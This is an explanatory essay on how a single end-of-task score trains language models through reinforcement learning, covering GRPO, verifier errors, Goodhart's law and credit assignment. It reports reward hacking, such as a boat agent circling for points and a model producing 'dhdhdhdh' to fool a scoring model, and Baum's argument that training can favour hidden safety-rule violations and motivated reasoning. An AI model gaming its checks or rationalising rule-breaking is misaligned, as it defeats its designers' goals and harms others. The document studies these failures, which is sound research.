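# Why a single end-of-task score can mislead reinforcement learning

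## How one score at the end of a task trains a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. For years, reinforcement learning was best known for its use in games and control problems. AI companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, after those models have learned to predict text.

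Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability depending on the situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). An *attempt*, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is one try at a task from the first step to the last.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat. The policy switches a heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat gets feedback at every step, but a language model usually gets a single number after it has written a whole solution or worked through a whole programming job, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. That number is a *terminal reward*. The *horizon* is the number of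 steps between the start of the task and its score, and for a language model it can be tens of thousands of tokens.

### The update

A policy has a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. Training has to find the direction in which to nudge them so that the average reward, J(θ), goes up. The standard answer is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

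Here τ is an attempt and R(τ) is its score. The term π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The 𝔼 is an average over many attempts. After the policy tries the task, the update pushes the probability of every action it took up or down in proportion to the score of the whole attempt.

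Lambert's derivation also explains why the method works well across different kinds of task. The probability of an attempt is a long product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Training therefore requires only the attempt and its score, with no theory of how the task works or why the attempt succeeded.

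The drawback is that one number multiplies every term in the formula's sum, whatever happened at that step, because R(τ) has no subscript t.

With scores of 0 and 1, this raw version makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and makes no update from failures, and its estimates are very noisy. Trainers therefore subtract from the score a baseline, roughly what they would expect the model to score on that task, and call the difference the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

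The formula treats all the steps of any one attempt alike. Averaged over unlimited attempts with an accurate score, it still points towards a higher success rate, but real training runs can only estimate that average from a limited number of attempts.

### Eight attempts, three successes

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate, token by token, how well the attempt is likely to turn out. PPO can then give different tokens different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model. That model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO instead samples several attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage as its score minus the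 group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and three succeed. The average score is 3/8, or 0.375. For scores of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), which is about 0.484. Each success gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. (Some versions use the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) writes out. It is slightly larger and would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

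*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general rule. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight this comes to:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

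Rare outcomes get a strong push, whether they are successes or failures. The total upward push always equals the total downward push. Here, three successes at 1.29 each and five failures at 0.77 each both come to about 3.9.

In GRPO's basic form, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. One of the three successful attempts might be 2,000 tokens long. If the policy uses the first 600 on a substitution that doesn't work and then solves the problem another way, all 2,000 tokens still get +1.29. A mistaken step like this, in an attempt that scored as a success, is a *lucky error*. Similarly, one of the five failures might be correct until an arithmetic error in the last line, but all of its tokens get −0.77.

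Tokens with the same advantage can still influence training by different amounts. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt before averaging over attempts, so a token in a long attempt counts for less. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changed the averaging so that every token counts equally regardless of the attempt's length, but neither version separates good steps from bad ones.

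In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight attempts get the same score, so every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on the policy. This is true whether eight failures were near misses or gibberish. *DAPO* discards such groups, whose tasks are currently too easy or too hard for the model, and samples more until the batch holds only groups with mixed scores. Adding this rule to the paper's other changes raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 percent.

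### Where the score comes from

A *verifier*, or checker, is the program, test suite or AI judge that produces the 0 or 1. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check supplies the score. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a neural network that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a simple check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one.

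*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that rewards given only at the end of an attempt can produce large gains in mathematical accuracy. It used GRPO, with 16 attempts per question, to train a model that had only learned to predict text. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming, the code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the quality of any reasoning step. Over the run, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. By the later stages, an attempt could be up to 65,536 tokens long, and all of those tokens shared one advantage.

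Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a wrong result that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right result that it rejects. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models both as random flips of a hidden correct label, each with its own rate, and assumes that the two rates add up to less than one. If they added up to one, right and wrong results would be equally likely to pass, and the score would carry no information.

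GRPO grades each attempt relative to the others in its group, so one verifier error changes the grades of all eight attempts. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the five failures, the group appears to have four successes. The failed attempt rises from −0.77 to +1.00, and the three real successes fall from +1.29 to +1.00. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the three real successes, that attempt falls from +1.29 to −0.58, and training discourages a correct solution.

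Designers try to avoid such errors. *DAPO* describes rewriting its mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, because programs often misread complicated expressions. It also reports that penalising attempts for exceeding the length limit added noise, since sound reasoning could lose points just for being long.

This kind of training is now central to how developers build leading models. Lambert says the compute used for training after the text-prediction stage is still growing rapidly, especially for reinforcement learning. In a common 2026 recipe, developers train several specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. The companies behind the most complex models don't publish their full methods,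 so it is hard to say what share of the total effort goes into this kind of training.

### When the score becomes the target

The *true reward* is what the designer of a training run wants, such as working software or a correct proof. The *proxy reward* is the measurable score that stands in for it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or training algorithms make it a target. The result in reinforcement learning is *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the proxy in a way that doesn't serve the true goal.

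Jack Clark and Dario Amodei give the classic example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and ramming other boats, but without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

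The boat earned its points along the way, though people often cite it in arguments about terminal rewards. DeepMind (2020) describes these points as reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for progress before it reaches the goal, and warns that such rewards can change which strategy is best. A single score for finishing quickly would have been closer to what the designers wanted, but the agent might have learned very little from it, because a beginner that never completes the course gets the same score every time. The boat is therefore good evidence about bad proxies and, if anything, a caution against rewarding intermediate steps carelessly.

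In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, described a language-model example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In one training run, a second language model scored solutions to mathematics problems. Training went well for a while, and then the reward suddenly jumped to near perfect. The solutions now began sensibly but trailed off into nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh", and the scoring model rated them as certainly correct. Its training data had contained no such string, and the training process had in effect searched for one.

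### A wrong score and wrong credit

The boat and the "dhdhdhdh" solutions are failures of measurement because they scored high despite bad results. The abandoned substitution in the successful attempt shows a different problem. The score was accurate because the answer was right, but the update still rewarded 600 tokens of useless work. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called *credit assignment*. A perfect verifier would fix the boat's problem but would not improve credit assignment. Scoring each step, for instance with a process reward model trained for that purpose, might improve it but adds another proxy that can itself be wrong.

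The two problems, misplaced credit and a score that measures the wrong thing, sometimes overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for a correct answer and another for reasoning that is logically accurate and complete, but the reward depends only on the answer. Rewarding bad reasoning that reaches a right answer is misplaced credit. If the designer wants reasoning that people can rely on, and not just right answers, the score also measures the wrong thing.

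Karpathy has criticized both the score and the way training assigns credit. The Decoder's article *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports that he called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game. His better-known complaint, about credit, comes from the interview with Patel. He imagined a policy making a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because minutes of work yield one number, which training then spreads over the entire attempt. He added that a person who had solved the problem would go back over the work and sort the good parts from the bad.

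This is an accurate description of GRPO. In his example, every token in each of the three successes would get an advantage of +5.69. He is also right that the score carries little information, since a yes-or-no score carries at most one bit. It is less clear that this does as much harm as he suggests. If a useless step appears equally often in successes and failures, the pushes it gets cancel out on average, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. His example can't show how many attempts that takes, or what happens to wrong turns that are more common among the successes.

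In the same interview, Karpathy said of reinforcement learning that "everything that we had before it is much worse". The earlier approach imitated human examples, whereas reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person has written down. He also thought it was unclear how to score partial solutions automatically, and he expected that any AI judge used for this could be gamed.

In the interview he said that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. But in a February 2026 post, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, he wrote that coding agents "basically work" and dated the change to the previous December. In April, in another post that Willison quotes, he said that AI had made "dramatic strides" in programming and in finding security flaws, and gave two reasons. Success in these areas is easy to check automatically, for example by whether a program passes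 its tests. These areas are also worth more to business customers, so the companies put most of their people on them.

The second reason makes it harder to judge terminal rewards by this progress, because some of the progress must come from the extra people and money. The progress also doesn't refute the complaint about the straw, since a wasteful method can still work when companies can afford enough attempts. But it is strong evidence against any claim that one score at the end is too little to learn from.

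## What theory says about maximising an imperfect reward

An imperfect proxy can still be worth training on. Exams measure some knowledge badly, but most students who study for an exam learn something. Researchers who study Goodhart's law formally try to establish when increasing the proxy reward also increases the true reward, and when it stops doing so.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separate four mechanisms:

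- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones.
- *Extremal*: proxy and goal go together over the ordinary range but come apart at extreme values that nobody had observed before.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal are correlated, but pushing the proxy up does nothing for the goal. Correct solutions might tend to be long because careful work takes space, but padding a wrong solution doesn't make it right.
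- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, learns what the measure is and games it.

Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" solutions look extremal, since they lay far outside the scoring model's training data. The list describes how things go wrong but not how often.

### Hackable proxies

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Write J₀(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J₁(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

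$$J_1(\pi') > J_1(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J_0(\pi') < J_0(\pi).$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some available policy π to another, π′, improves the score but worsens the result. An unhackable proxy allows no such pair of policies. This standard is demanding because a single pair rules out the proxy, even if training would never make that switch or π′ is still a good policy.

Few proxies meet the standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including those that choose partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving every policy the same score. (The theorem sets aside the case where the true reward itself is the same for every policy.)

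*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point in a space of many dimensions. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. If that direction differs at all between the proxy and the true reward, some small step slightly raises the proxy and slightly lowers the true reward. A policy in the interior of the space can take that step because it can move a little in any direction.

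The result weakens if only a finite list of policies is available. Useful unhackable proxies then exist, such as one that treats two policies as equally good and ranks the rest correctly. This helps little with neural networks, because their parameters can vary continuously.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

A proxy reward can be hackable even if training never finds a change of policy that raises it while lowering the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues explain why training on a proxy often increases the true reward at first and then reduces it.

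The points that represent possible policies form a solid with flat faces. From a point inside the solid, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward, as long as the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face, which it can't cross because no action can have a frequency below zero. Training then moves the policy along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy most, and moving that way may lower the true reward.

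Whether the true reward falls depends on the direction in which training moves. Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, both of length one. If the face forces training to move at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, on the side away from the true reward, each unit of movement raises the proxy by cos φ and changes the true reward by cos(φ + θ). That change is negative once the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, the true reward falls when training moves more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction. Each new face turns the path further from that direction, so the risk of a fall grows as training continues.

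To see how common the fall is, the researchers built small artificial worlds: grids of up to 14 squares a side, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. In the rest, maximising the proxy caused no such drop. The falls were milder for agents that gave most weight to immediate reward. The 19.3 percent includes drops of any size and depends on the choice of worlds, so it shouldn't be applied to language models.

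The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. A trainer can't observe the true reward but can, at least in small environments, measure how fast the proxy grows per unit of movement, which is cos φ. The true reward cannot fall while this rate is above sin θ, so the trainer stops when the rate drops below that. If θ is 30 degrees, this means stopping once the proxy is growing at less than half its fastest possible rate. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule guards against the worst true reward within θ of the proxy, while most other rewards in that range would have kept rising.

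The rule also needs a value for θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and a designer who knows this angle already knows a good deal about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive expert judgements. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that a severe fall is plausibly the default, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The claim about the breaking point is well supported, since nobody has a trustworthy θ for a goal like "be a good assistant". The claim about the default is much less secure, because the toy experiments don't support it, though they are too far from real systems to refute it.

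### When the score is value plus error

The size of the errors matters as well as their direction. Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where V is an attempt's true value and X is an independent error, and consider only attempts with a very high U.

If V and X are both standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the expected true value of an attempt that scores u is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,U)}{\operatorname{Var}(U)}\,u = \frac{u}{2}.$$

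Half of a high score is luck. In this regressional variant of Goodhart's law, true value falls short of the score, but stricter selection always brings more true value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is one example. The table compares the two kinds of error, with V standard normal in both cases.

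| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, a fairly large true value plus a fairly large error is likelier than a single enormous draw of either, so a score of 10 usually means about 5 of each. With heavy-tailed errors, a single huge error is the likelier explanation, and the attempt's true value is close to average. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of ever-higher scores, the expected true value falls back to its average without selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though in this model the result is no worse than the starting point.

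Trainers often try to limit such damage with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, but this may not help here. Suppose a new policy behaves like the reference in 999 attempts out of 1,000, and in the remaining one the error in its reward is above 10,000. With the t distribution from the table, its average proxy reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 (zero would mean no change). Its true value hasn't improved. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small penalty. They don't claim that training will find such a policy. They think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow the true value to rise.

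They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1 percent of attempts would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Yet other researchers have measured true quality falling when reward models are heavily optimised. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value. Without independence, the result can fail even if errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the scorer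 is exact for excellent and terrible attempts, but its error for middling ones (V between −1 and 1) is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling attempts with large positive errors, and the expected true value falls back to zero as the penalty weakens.

A score of 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent the catastrophe. This is an advantage of pass-or-fail scoring, but it doesn't make the score safe. If a verifier always accepts one kind of wrong result, a policy that produces only that result gets a perfect average score and no true reward. The risk then depends on whether the policy can find the flaw.

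### Why a more capable agent needs a better objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build a theory around that dependence on ability. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and a check of the final result is a simple example. They compare two robots that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network and falls over, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward function. It would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be terrible for everyone else. They define a catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold that lies somewhere between the performance levels of these two robots.

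Their main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. To stay above the threshold V†, the proxy r̂ must carry at least this much information about the true reward r*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Information is in bits. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best reward function that someone ignorant of the designer's wishes could choose. The divergence compares two weighted coins, which land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p_att is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed at. It appears because the designer doesn't know in advance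 which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy needs a safe option for each situation that might arise.

Their example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. They suggest that a single outcome, which is a long history of logs and requests, could take terabytes to specify, and that an adequate plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Designers can fix any single failure once they notice it, but they can't list every possible failure beforehand.

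The bound depends mostly on those estimates. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p_att is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is far smaller than an ordinary training set. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare among all conceivable histories, or if p_att is much smaller than one in a million.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups that share a reward. They argue that the bound stays large, but their argument assumes that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. This seems wrong for broad groups, because an agent will find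 it far easier to keep the power on somehow than to produce one exact sequence of log entries.

Capability still matters despite these objections. The same proxy may work well for one model and fail for a more capable successor. The paper's last theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", uses a KL penalty to hold the agent near the harmless untrained policies. However little information the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength then does better than the harmless baseline, provided that those untrained policies aren't all equally good. The theorem doesn't say how to find that strength.

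### Reasoning that nobody grades

Language models usually write out some reasoning before they act, and an end-of-task reward usually does not score it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can distort this reasoning anyway. Baum considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and sometimes penalised for breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule yields a higher average reward even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle, when the agent should treat it as evidence of what the designers intended. Baum adds that a similar analysis applies to *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning skewed towards a convenient conclusion.

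This could happen through the policy gradient, which gives the reasoning and the action in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose a model is unsure whether a rule covers its task. In half its attempts, it concludes that the rule applies, takes the slower permitted route, and scores 0.4 on average. In the other half, it concludes that the rule doesn't apply and averages 0.7 after penalties. The update has no term for whether the rule really applied. It compares each score with the overall average of 0.55, so on average, concluding that the rule doesn't apply gets a positive advantage and concluding that it does gets a negative one.

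People have had a version of this argument about human minds. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* argues that if the brain trained its visual system to favour perceptions with pleasant consequences, people would learn not to see lions, because seeing one leads to a frightening day. A commenter quoted in the same blog's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* objected that reinforcement learning compares an action with the alternatives in the same situation. When there is a lion, noticing it and running away works out better than not noticing it.

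The objection is a good one, and it also limits Baum's argument. Motivated reasoning increases reward only where the score leaves out the consequences of being wrong. A model that rationalises a false lemma will usually get the wrong answer and lose the reward, but it may lose nothing by rationalising a breach of a safety rule, because the harm falls on somebody else.

Some evidence suggests that scoring only the answer can change how a model reasons. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), the reward depended only on the final answer, but training still moved the model towards its "thinking" mode. The proposed cause is that responses resembling that mode tended to receive higher advantages. This supports the mechanism but doesn't test Baum's conclusion, because more thinking is not the same as dishonest thinking.

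### Whether one number can express the goal

In all the results so far, the true reward is a number and only the proxy is in doubt. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a bold case for a single number in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and deal with rival squirrels. They argued that in a rich enough environment, maximising a simple reward requires all these abilities, so nobody has to specify them separately. DeepSeek-R1's gains from little more than right-or-wrong scores fit this hypothesis well. But the hypothesis is about how abilities arise, and an agent can become very able in pursuit of the wrong goal. The paper also offers no guarantee about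 how much experience the learning would take.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They argued that many real goals combine several conflicting ones, and that an agent should keep a separate score for each. Such an agent can adapt when priorities change, whereas one trained on a single combined score may have to learn again. They also warned that an agent maximising a single number may sacrifice whatever the number leaves out.

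Part of their case is a mathematical point about weighted sums. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. With any weights that add up to one, the balanced policy gets 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5. Maximising a weighted sum therefore never selects the balanced policy, even if the designer would much prefer it.

The lower of the two scores is also a single number, and maximising it does select the balanced policy, which gets 4 while the others get 0. The problem is therefore with adding the scores. A terminal reward can use the lower score because it is computed from the whole finished attempt, while rewards that accumulate step by step can't easily express the lower of two totals. But training maximises an average over attempts, so no score for individual attempts can by itself require, for example, that failures be spread evenly among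 different groups of users.

In practice, designers do add separate criteria into one score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines medical answers scored this way, using a list of criteria called a rubric. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see what raised the score. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the score considerably, while naming only the general topic added nothing. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by only about one point. The incentive to mention items without analysing them therefore existed before any training. The paper limits its argument to the objective, since an optimiser might not fully follow the incentive.

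Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives another argument for Vamplew's point about changing priorities. If a user of a disease predictor thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, that user should act whenever the probability of disease is at least one in five. A predictor trained to report accurate probabilities can serve both this user and others who weigh the two errors differently. If the developer builds one user's weighting into the training, the predictor may stop making distinctions that other users need, and no later adjustment can recover them. Gans extends the argument to training on human feedback, which helps when the objective is stable and correct but reduces flexibility when the objective is uncertain or has several parts.

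The main proofs cover only yes-or-no outcomes and rest on a condition that can fail for some common weightings. Gans also finds an exception where building preferences in can be better, which is when users struggle to apply the right decision rule themselves, as many chatbot users seem to. So the best argument against a single number is that designers rarely know the right one in advance and often change their minds. The argument that no such number exists is weaker.

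### What the theorems leave out

Most of these results describe the best policy for a given reward, but training doesn't produce that policy. Maier and colleagues list three reasons: the network can't represent the ideal policy exactly, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and the optimiser stops before reaching the optimum. Even with a perfect reward, the model's behaviour would therefore differ somewhat from what the designer asked for.

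An agent may not learn to maximise the reward it is trained on, and that gap can matter a great deal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Comparing the proxy with the true reward would not reveal this problem, because the two agreed in every training level. But imperfect training can also prevent harm. The catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe requires an agent that knows its environment and maximises without error, and an agent that maximises less well may never leave the region where the proxy works.

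Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) therefore starts from the training process rather than an ideal maximiser. It introduces the Trait Selection Decomposition framework, which measures the training pressures that make a given trait more or less common in a model. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Such measurements could be used to test an argument like Baum's, by tracking whether convenient reasoning spreads during training and how fast.

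The theorems about proxies compare whole policies by their average rewards, as if those averages were known exactly. They don't account for a limited number of attempts or include a rule for assigning credit by dividing one score among many steps.

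## What theory says about sharing one score among many steps

Suppose the score is always 1 when an attempt achieves what the designer wanted and 0 when it doesn't, so no policy can game it. The training algorithm still has to determine from that one number which of several thousand steps the policy should repeat.

### Right on average

The policy gradient multiplies every step of an attempt by the score of the whole attempt, R(τ). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give an equivalent formula in which each step has its own weight:

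$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Q_π(s_t, a_t) is the average score the policy would get by taking action a_t in situation s_t and then carrying on as usual. Nobody knows Q for a language model, so the simplest method, REINFORCE, estimates it with the score of a single attempt. This estimate is unbiased, so if the policy replayed the rest of the attempt many times from the same point, luck in later steps would average out, leaving only the effect of the step itself. But the estimate is very noisy, because the policy normally plays the rest only once.

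Suppose a policy can take either a sound step or a flawed one at some point in a task. Attempts with the sound step succeed 60 percent of the time, and attempts with the flawed step succeed 30 percent of the time, perhaps because a later step repairs the damage. Training therefore rewards the flawed step in 30 percent of the attempts with it (lucky errors) and punishes the sound step in 40 percent of the attempts with that step.

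GRPO helps by comparing attempts. If four attempts in a group of eight contain the sound step and the other four contain the flawed one, the net update favors whichever step appeared in more successful attempts. It favors the sound step about 71 percent of the time and the flawed step about 10 percent, and the two tie about 19 percent of the time.

When updates are small, it does little damage if one in ten points the wrong way, because correct updates outnumber wrong ones by about seven to one. If ten groups were pooled with the policy held fixed, the flawed step would be ahead of the sound one only about 0.2 percent of the time. Lucky errors alone are therefore weak evidence that training is going wrong. Large updates are riskier because a few unlucky groups early on can make the sound step so rare that later groups hardly contain it.

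### Why long tasks are harder

How many attempts it takes to compare two options depends mostly on the gap between their success rates. A common rule of thumb asks for a gap of at least two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in the estimated gap. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed with each option is then

$$n \approx \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

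| Success rates | Gap | Attempts needed with each option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | about 200 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | about 5,000 |

Long attempts are hard to learn from when many decisions each matter a little, as they probably do in most long projects. Length alone doesn't cause this difficulty. If one decision settles whether a 50,000-token attempt succeeds, the gap for that decision is large and a handful of attempts will reveal it.

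The choices in a long attempt cannot all matter much. If an attempt consists of T independent choices, each a coin flip between two options, the squares of the T gaps add up to at most 1 under any pass-or-fail rule. So if the choices are equally important, no gap can exceed 1/√T, which is 0.1 for 100 choices and 0.02 for 2,500 (the bottom row of the table).

Every attempt provides evidence about all 2,500 choices at once. About 10,000 attempts, with each option tried half the time at every choice, would be enough to meet the two-standard-error rule for every gap. The worse option would still look better at around 2 percent of the choices. In this idealised case, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of choices.

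The idealised case doesn't apply to language models, because they almost never face exactly the same text twice and can learn from repeated choices only by generalising across similar situations. Real attempts are also very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

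### At most one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. For a task the policy solves 1 percent of the time, it is only 0.08 bits, because the trainer could have guessed nearly every result beforehand. If the choices in an attempt are independent, the amounts of information that the score gives about each of them can't add up to more than this total.

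Finding one fatal mistake among 64 turns takes six bits of information, since 2⁶ is 64, and finding it among 131,000 tokens takes about 17. One failing score can't provide that much. A reviewer who marked each of the 64 turns right or wrong could provide up to 64 bits per attempt, but fewer if the marks were predictable or unreliable.

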